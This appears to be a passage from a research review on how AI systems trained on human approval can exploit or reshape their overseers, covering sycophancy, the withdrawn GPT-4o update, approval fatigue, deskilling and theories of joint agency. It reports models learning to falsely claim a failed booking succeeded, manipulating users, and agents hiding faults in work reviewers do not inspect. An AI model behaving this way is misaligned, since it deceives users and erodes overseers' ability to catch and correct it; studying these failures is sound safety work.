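In another setting, a flight-booking tool failed and users could not see the error. They gave poor ratings to a model that admitted the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The false report worked on all users because they all lacked the same information.

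Williams and colleagues also gave some trained models a private space to write out their reasoning. There, the models usually presented harmful advice as good for the user, though they quite often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. A model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answers, so this does not show whether the models intended to manipulate anyone. The experiment shows what training can do if susceptible users exist, but not how common such users are among real people.

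Paid raters are harder to target. The model usually has no information about which rater will judge an answer, so it can exploit only errors that are common among raters. A coding agent may have much more information, because the material it reads can include a reviewer's name, past comments and instructions. The agent could then produce different kinds of faulty work for different reviewers.

Some developers use AI raters to replace or filter human feedback. Williams and colleagues had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped making false reports and began talking users out of travelling, which the researchers found harder to detect. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to help, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

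Shapira and colleagues are more hopeful about feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by other models, because it need not inherit human raters' liking for agreement. But an AI rater trained on human preferences can inherit it, as their tests of reward models show. Williams and colleagues add that AI raters also have limited information and can be exploited.

### A rater whose preferences change

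An AI may also change the rater's idea of good work, which stayed fixed in the earlier cases even when the rater applied it badly. A reviewer who reads an agent's code for a year may come to like its compressed style. They may then approve changes that they would once have sent back as unreadable, and by their new standards these approvals would not be mistakes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally. The standard model of reinforcement learning has a set of situations *s*, a set of actions *a*, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. The paper adds a person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s*′ is the situation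 after the action. The same event can therefore be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another. The AI's actions can change θ, and so change which reward function applies.

In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. As he is now, Bob would rate this at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total for showing him conspiracy theories three times depends on which Bob does the scoring:

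| Whose preferences count | Total for three steps | Best policy for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | Show them |

Bob's initial preferences can be a bad guide too, though they seem the obvious choice. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, an AI that served those preferences would keep him that way, even if he later started to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious permits an AI's policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing, so in Bob's case the AI would do nothing.

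They do not assume that influence is bad, since a teacher or therapist is supposed to change people. They add that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. For example, the reviewer may have disliked the compressed style at first only because it was unfamiliar. The equations don't determine which version of the reviewer counts, so an assessor has to decide and say why. To call this reviewer absorbed, the assessor needs a measure of quality that does not come from the reviewer's current taste, such as how often the software fails or how long other people take to repair it. A reviewer who becomes less attentive or less skilled is a separate problem, because their idea of good work may not have changed.

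Delaying the rating helps with some of this. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that raters give feedback only after seeing the consequences of a chatbot's advice, which a language model can simulate to save time. Someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out, so the chatbot can get a high rating by making that outcome look good. A developer might similarly wait to rate a change until it has run for a month, when a false claim that it works would be less likely to get a high rating.

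A delay also gives the AI more time to influence the rater, who may already have changed by the time they give the rating. Carroll and colleagues find that looking further ahead can either discourage or encourage such influence. A system that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it because disappointed users lose interest. In Bob's case, looking further ahead encourages influence, because influencing him pays off only from the third step. If the rating is based on simulated rather than real consequences, it is also only as good as the simulation.

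### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

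Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th and began restoring the old version on the 28th. In its first statement, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

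OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model and then to help judge whether the training had worked. The user tests could not be an independent check on the training, because a liking for flattery would raise the results of both. The experts' doubts came from a different source, so they were more informative than their small number suggested. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good.

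This evidence comes from a product in real use, but it relies on OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects. Its account supports the view that user ratings contributed, but does not establish how much.

### Why people approve of flattery

The GPT-4o trial users were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing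 to use them again.

Flattery from a machine may appeal to people partly because it can pass for an impartial opinion. In another of these experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Knowing that models flatter them may not protect users much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware of the flattery.

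People may dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people each use one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy or to get help writing emails. They told one version to put accuracy first and two to flatter users, one more than the other, and left the fourth unchanged. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the unchanged one.

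If this holds more widely, training on approval would discourage an agent from maintaining its position when challenged, but would give it little reason to become ever more flattering. A code reviewer may react differently from these participants, because faulty code eventually causes the reviewer trouble.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Sycophancy was still common in late 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in extended conversations and found failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy cut Gemini's rate to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. It also made the models colder. Gemini's replies failed the coldness test 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. If users rate cold answers lower, further training on their approval could undo the improvement.

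The problem does not seem to be growing, however. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models from 17 companies. All gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, but newer models were no worse than older ones.

Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of openly documented models. Before training on preferences, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is compatible with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which preferences can raise or lower sycophancy.

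A later stage of training on automatically checked tasks did not remove the flattery either. One of the models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time before that stage and 93.5% after it. Rewards for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems may do little to discourage flattery on other subjects.

Yang and colleagues studied fairly small models trained on existing preference datasets, not a loop like the one behind Cursor's Composer, where approval could matter more. Still, their results mean that an agent can be sycophantic before its overseer has rated anything. To find out what training on the overseer's approval contributed, an assessor has to compare the agent before and after that training, on the same tasks and using a measure of quality that the overseer did not supply.

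## How continued use changes the overseer

An AI can change its overseer even if it learns nothing from the overseer's verdicts. The reviewer who accepted 20% of the coding agent's bad changes at first and 80% a year later may have changed in any of three ways. They may pay less attention and so miss faults they would still recognise if they looked closely. They may have lost skill and so miss faults even when they read the code carefully. Or their beliefs or standards may have shifted, so that they notice the same feature of the code but no longer count it as a fault. Rest may restore attention, but recovering lost skill takes practice, and a reviewer whose standards have shifted may not think anything needs fixing.

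### The ironies of automation

The classic account of lost attention and skill comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both tasks become harder once the machine does the ordinary work.

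Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

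Taking over is difficult because an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level, but an out-of-practice operator may overcorrect and make it swing around the target. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. People who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for it. An emergency leaves no time for this, and the fault is likely to be unusual and need more than normal skill.

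Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills by controlling plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

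Her argument applies only partly to coding agents. A reviewer can usually leave a proposed change waiting for a day, so lack of time matters less than in a plant. The vigilance experiments are also an imperfect guide, because their participants had too little to look at and a reviewer often has too much. The point about skill applies more directly, since a developer who reviews an agent's code all day writes less of their own.

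### The approval cycle

The control systems Bainbridge described did not change with how carefully people monitored them. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to systems that are trained on their overseer's approvals. Training on a tired overseer's approvals favours output that is easy to approve, and that output reduces scrutiny further. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could confine its failures to the uninspected work.

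Mitchell and colleagues assemble the cycle from separate findings of varying strength, and nobody has observed the whole cycle in one product. Cursor trains on its users' responses, and experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on imperfect verdicts can raise approval without raising quality. There is also evidence that people tire of approving. The claim that easy output reduces later scrutiny has the least direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that people mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. These findings help explain why someone accepts a particular answer, but they don't show whether people check less as such answers accumulate.

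Even if every step is real, the effects may be too small to sustain one another. If each extra 10 percentage points of careless approval led, through training, to another 3, an initial rise of 10 points would level off at about 14 (10 + 3 + 0.9 + …). It would keep growing only if each round added at least as much as the one before. That is less likely when careful users, automatic tests and later bug reports contribute to the training signal.

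### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%.

These rates do not prove inattention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, though a plan probably gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

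To find out what people miss, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

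Fatigue could explain the decline, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so most of the failure needs another explanation. They may have approved it because the code was not their own and they had little at stake. The decline may also have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, so people who click quickly could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. The company published the results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

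By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Users who turn off the prompts stop supplying careless approvals for training, but they also stop checking the actions those prompts covered.

### Cognitive surrender

People may also accept a machine's answer without first forming their own view, even when they are alert. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

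Three experiments with 1,372 people used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven questions alone, while another 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation.

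| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and accurate | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the tempting one, so the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

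Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the later experiments, neither time pressure nor combining payment with feedback on each answer eliminated the effect on accuracy.

These participants were asking for help with a puzzle rather than judging finished work. The experiments also did not follow anyone over months of use, so they cannot show that surrender grows. They do suggest that a check can be weak from the first day. An assessor who finds a reviewer accepting 80% of bad changes should not assume that the reviewer used to do better.

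### Loss of unaided skill

To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to see them work without the machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) could do this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* because four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but switched it on only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

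Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the rate before the AI arrived.

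Differences between the patients may account for some of the fall in detection. The date of an examination determined whether AI was used, but people who came before AI was introduced could differ from those who came after. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) argues that differences between the patients probably remain even after statistical adjustment. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

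If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, since three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the looking. Shorter withdrawal times would have suggested reduced effort.

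Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. For an overseer, the loss matters if their check on the AI depended on the skill. A reviewer can forget some of a programming language's syntax and still be useful, but has to be able to tell whether a program handles rare inputs.

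Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills needed to oversee the AI. Comparing their work before and after they began using it would not reveal this, because they had no skill to lose. An assessor would have to compare them with people who learned the job without AI.

### Beliefs that grow in conversation

An attentive, skilled overseer may still come to share the AI's mistakes. The experiments by Glickman and Sharot support this possibility, since AI amplified people's biases more than other people did. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen with chatbots. A user expresses a false belief and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes more convinced and says so, and the chatbot adapts in turn. In 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of a language model playing the user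 and another the chatbot, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, simulated users are weak evidence of how people would respond.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this two-way influence in real chat logs. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated conversations containing 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

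The statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For a message from the person, the log-odds of endorsing a delusion are

α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂.

Here α is the person's baseline, *z*₁ is the remaining push from the chatbot's earlier messages, and *z*₂ is the remaining push from the person's own earlier messages. Each β measures how strongly the corresponding push acts. A similar formula covers the chatbot's messages. A push is multiplied by *e*^(−λ) each time the speaker who receives it takes a turn, so its half-life is (ln 2)/λ of that speaker's turns.

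Mehta and colleagues compared this model with a one-way version in which the chatbot's messages had no effect on the person. The two-way model fitted the data significantly better (likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, three degrees of freedom), but with so many messages even a small improvement would be statistically significant. The log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, improved by about 1%.

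| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The person's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the person was greater. The effect of a single message was short-lived in both directions, and only about 8% of the chatbot's influence on the person remained three turns later. But new delusional messages often arrived before the effects of earlier ones had faded, and these effects accumulated. Periods of raised influence from the chatbot lasted for about nine of the person's messages, while periods of raised influence from the person lasted for about four of the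 chatbot's messages.

On average, the chatbot influenced itself most. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so. If coding agents behave similarly, a reviewer could see a mistaken assumption from early in a session repeated in the plan, the code and the summary.

That comparison is speculative, because these people were not overseers. Most or all of them came to the study through media contacts or a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study had no comparison group of people whose conversations had gone well. The labels were also unreliable. A majority of human raters agreed with the language model on only 67% of the participants' messages that it marked as delusional.

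The method tests for Granger causality, meaning whether the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the person's later ones beyond what the person's own earlier messages predict. A positive result does not prove that the chatbot's messages influenced the person, because something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could lead the person both to draw more delusional replies from the chatbot and to write more delusional messages later. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately prolonging someone's delusions would be unethical.

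Even if the person and the chatbot were proven to influence each other, that would not make them a single agent, just as two people in an escalating argument influence each other but remain separate agents.

Severe cases seem to be rare. Sharma and colleagues used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs or lead to judgements or actions at odds with the user's values. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

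The low figure for software is only weak evidence of good oversight, because the analysis screened out purely technical tool use at the start and its definitions did not count handing over technical tasks as a distortion of the user's actions. A developer who approved unread code all day might not appear in the results.

The ratings are more relevant to the approval cycle. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and they may sometimes have good reasons to defer to the AI. But a developer who trains on such ratings could reward an AI for weakening its users' judgement.

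Much less is known about whether an overseer's standards shift at work. Neither the chat logs nor the Claude conversations show whether a reviewer's idea of good code changes over time. Researchers could measure this by asking the same reviewers to judge the same code months apart, giving them enough time and help to rule out inattention and lost skill.

### When agreeing more is reasonable

Some of these effects may fade as people adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also cite users' reports of failing attention, but early reports cannot show whether the problem will last.

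Adaptation also depends on feedback. Someone who opens a useless search result notices within seconds, but a reviewer may never learn that a change they approved caused a failure months later. Bainbridge similarly argued that plant operators acquire a working knowledge of the process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results.

Approving more can also be the right response to a better AI. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system may be the best policy. Based on their figures, if people kept using the chatbot in the same way, they would do better with it than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. At that threshold, they would be right about 45.8% of the time either way (36.2% × 71.0% + 63.8% × 31.5% ≈ 45.8%).

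A reviewer can benefit in the same way. Suppose half of the agent's changes are bad at first and the reviewer accepts 20% of the bad ones, so 10% of all proposed changes are bad and accepted. A year later, only 5% of the changes are bad. The reviewer has noticed the improvement, so he or she checks less and accepts 80% of the bad ones. Now only 4% of all proposed changes are bad and accepted, so the software is better and the reviewer has saved time.

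This defence works only if the reviewer has good evidence that the agent has improved, such as fewer failures in use, and not just a more persuasive summary. Even a reviewer who is right to check less has become a weaker overseer, because they now catch one bad change in five instead of four in five. Checking less for good reasons is a form of delegation, and does not by itself mean that the agent has absorbed the reviewer.

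## What theories of joint agency require of the pair

People can constantly adjust to each other without acting together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of pedestrians who avoid colliding on a crowded pavement while each goes their own way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered around a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers might make the same movements as part of a performance, but only they would be acting together. Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the people intend, and most theories of joint agency start from that idea.

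One party cannot make an action joint just by believing it is. Someone may stop to help with a stalled car and think "we are pushing it", when the other person is only stretching against it before a run. A reviewer who says "we fixed the bug" may likewise be right about their own intention and wrong about the coding agent's.

### Interlocking intentions

For Bratman, an intention is part of a plan. Someone who intends to visit a sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, rules out buying a ticket to Paris for the same dates, and does not reopen the decision without new information. He argues that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if five things are true:

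- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other in ways that keep the trip on course.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
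- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The travellers need not think about these conditions explicitly, and they may have different reasons for going.

A reviewer can easily intend to produce working software together with a coding agent. Whether the agent can intend this too depends on whether its plans function as intentions do. A written plan partly does, since it breaks a task into steps and excludes steps that would conflict. It would function more like an intention if the agent returned to it after an interruption and adjusted its own part when the reviewer's part changed. Bratman identifies intentions by their function and allows that different psychological mechanisms might serve it, so his account doesn't exclude machines in advance.

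An agent that knowingly gets faults past the reviewer would fail his conditions, however well it plans. The reviewer intends the software to work, and a change that succeeds because the reviewer cannot see its faults does not succeed through that intention. The arrangement is also hidden from the reviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an activity may not be shared if one participant's motive is too manipulative. An agent that absorbs its overseer by concealment is therefore a poor candidate for joint agency in this sense. An agent that has unintentionally adapted to the reviewer's blind spots might still meet the conditions.

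A standard objection, from the philosopher David Velleman, is that people can intend only what they can settle, and neither traveller can settle what both will do. Bratman replies that each traveller can be confident that if they continue, the other will too. A reviewer may well have this confidence in an agent, but that does not show that the agent intends anything. Someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon because they are confident in a good forecast, even though the weather has no intentions.

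*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A reviewer who can reject the agent's work is more like the conductor, so the pair may fall outside the theory's scope. That would not prove that the reviewer and the agent cannot act together. Failing to meet the five conditions would not prove it either, because Bratman offers them as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary.

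### Joint commitment

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from what people can demand of each other. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta is in a position to rebuke him and tell him to keep going, but a passer-by is not. José also needs her agreement to drop out without fault. Gilbert explains both facts with a joint commitment. Two people form one when each openly expresses readiness for it and both know they have done so. They must then act as if a single body had adopted the goal, and normally neither can cancel the commitment alone.

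On Gilbert's account, the parties' private aims can differ from their collective goal. Marta and José could each secretly plan to sabotage the walk, and reaching the bank would still be their collective goal. By the same reasoning, an agent that aimed to get its work accepted and a reviewer who wanted only to clear the queue could be jointly committed to producing working software. Evidence about what the agent is pursuing matters a great deal on Bratman's account, but on Gilbert's it would not settle whether the pair has a collective goal.

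It is harder to say whether the agent can be committed at all. It can print "I'll get started", but those words may not bind it to anything, and few people would think it entitled to rebuke a reviewer who closed the session. The reviewer's freedom to leave is less of a problem, because Gilbert allows for two people who walk together only as long as that suits them both. Oversight requires a similar understanding, since a reviewer who needed the agent's agreement to stop it would lose much of the power to oversee it.

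Many philosophers think Gilbert's account requires too much. Bratman imagines string players who have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. He thinks they could still play a quartet together. If he is right, a lack of obligations between a reviewer and an agent would not prevent them from acting jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that Gilbert's account is circular, because expressing readiness to each other already looks like something people do together.

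### Acting as a member of a "we"

Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* distinguishes acting as a private person, even towards a shared goal, from acting as a member of a group. People acting as members act for the group's reasons, treat the goal as the group's, and are collectively committed to it. A member can have a reason to help paint the clubhouse because the group has decided to paint it, even without personally caring whether it gets painted. Members normally need the group's permission to withdraw.

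A software team might require tests with every change. A developer who follows this rule because it is the team's rule meets the first of Tuomela's criteria. A coding agent may instead follow it because it appears in the agent's instructions, or because training rewarded similar behaviour, and the resulting code could look the same. Tuomela argues that people who act as group members have less incentive to leave the work to others. Similarly, an agent acting as a group member would be expected to avoid shortcuts that get its own change accepted but make more work for the rest of the team. Seeing an agent avoid them would be only weak evidence that it acts as a group member, since training could produce the same restraint.

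The reviewer's attitude also matters, because a reviewer who thinks "we" may mean only the human team and regard the agent as equipment. If the reviewer does include the agent, replacing its model with a new version need not end the group, because in Tuomela's account a group can survive changes in its membership.

### A less demanding form of shared intention

Young children seem to do things together before they can reason about other people's beliefs and intentions. Pacherie (2013), in *Intentional joint agency*, therefore proposes a "lite" form of shared intention. Under her conditions, as quoted in the lecture notes *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention*, two people share an intention to do something if each sees themselves as part of a team of two and believes the other does too, each reasons that doing it is best for the team, and each therefore intends to do their part.

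The reasoning involved differs from ordinary strategic reasoning. Suppose a reviewer and an agent can each follow one of two naming conventions, A or B. Each gains 2 if both follow A, 1 if both follow B, and nothing if they differ. Someone who asks "What should I do, given what the other will do?" can conclude only that they should match the other, while someone who asks "What should we do?" can conclude that both should follow A.

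An agent that chooses A may have reasoned this way, or may just have seen A more often in its training data. The word "we" in its written reasoning would not show which it was. The conditions also refer to how each party thinks of itself and what it believes about the other. They require less skill at reading minds than Bratman's conditions do, but an assessor still has to decide whether the agent has the relevant kind of mind.

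Bratman instead objects that we need to know what shared intentions do before we can tell which forms of reasoning produce them. This approach is practical for studying a coding agent, because what the agent does after making a plan is easier to observe than how it arrived at the plan.

These accounts all require each party to have an intention, a commitment or a view of itself as a member of the group. Whether the pair qualifies therefore depends on whether the AI can have such states, which is unsettled. If a state counts as an intention because of its role in planning, a sufficiently stable AI might have intentions, but planning well would not be enough if intending requires consciousness.

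### Group agents

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a definition of agency that he developed with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, motivational states that specify how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some will go to the kitchen. A company can meet these conditions if it has a view of its market, a profit target and a way of setting prices.

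List's requirement for group agency differs from Bratman's requirement for shared intention. Workers who strike together may share an intention, but List does not count them as a group agent, because the agency remains with the individual workers. A person can also belong to a group agent without sharing its goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the United States funds a graduate student's physics research to win the space race, and the student contributes to that effort while caring only about a career and a mortgage. A reviewer could be in the same position.

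For the reviewer and the coding agent, the representing states might include test results and a list of known bugs. The motivating states might be the standards for accepting changes, and the pair acts by changing the software. These conditions apply to the pair as a whole, so an assessor can look for the states without first deciding whether the AI has its own intentions.

Finding a file that represents things and a rule that sets a goal is too weak a test for calling the pair an agent. List argues that we are provisionally justified in treating a group as an agent when we cannot make sense of its behaviour otherwise. If the reviewer's aims explain everything and the AI merely carries them out, the reviewer is the only agent we need to explain the result. If the reviewer simply gives the responses the AI has learned to elicit, the AI's behaviour explains the result and the reviewer adds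 little. Both cases therefore count against treating the pair as a group agent. The best candidates are pairs in which both parties make a difference and the result follows a goal that neither party's aims explain.

List also distinguishes evidence of agency from agency itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List regards the usefulness of such predictions only as good evidence that the three conditions hold.

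### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

List mainly compares group agents with AI systems. Both can pursue goals without being individual humans, and both take in information from several sources and have to keep their beliefs reasonably consistent. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on "social" hardware, whereas a robot runs on electronic hardware and an animal on biological hardware. He expects the boundaries to blur as technology becomes part of social systems. A reviewer and a coding agent would combine different kinds of hardware, but this would not prevent the pair from being an agent if List is right that agency does not depend on the hardware.

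The parallel is limited because a company's attitudes depend on those of the members who make it up, whereas the people who design or operate an AI system usually only cause its behaviour. This difference matters for the reward loop, where the reviewer can have both roles. The reviewer's verdict is part of the pair's decision when a release needs it, but when developers also train the agent on that verdict, the reviewer is only a cause of the agent's later behaviour.

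### Three judges and one software change

Pettit has argued that some groups have minds of their own because they can hold views that their members do not. The argument rests on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. List (2009) explains it in *The theory of judgment aggregation* with three judges in a contract case, but it works equally well with a coding agent, a reviewer and an automated checker. Suppose these three vote on a software change, and all accept that it should be merged if and only if it does what was asked and is safe to release.

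| | Does what was asked? | Safe to release? | Should go in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Automated checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not. It holds that the change meets both requirements and should nevertheless stay out.

One repair is to vote only on the two requirements and derive the conclusion from the results. The group then accepts the change, although two of the three judges oppose it and the only one in favour is the agent that wrote it. If the judges vote only on the conclusion, the group rejects the change but has no agreed reason for doing so.

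No cleverer count of the votes would help. List and Pettit proved that a voting rule cannot meet four conditions at once when the questions are connected in this way. The rule must:

- work for every combination of consistent and complete individual views
- always produce a consistent and complete group view
- decide each statement by the same standard, using only the votes on that statement
- give every judge equal weight.

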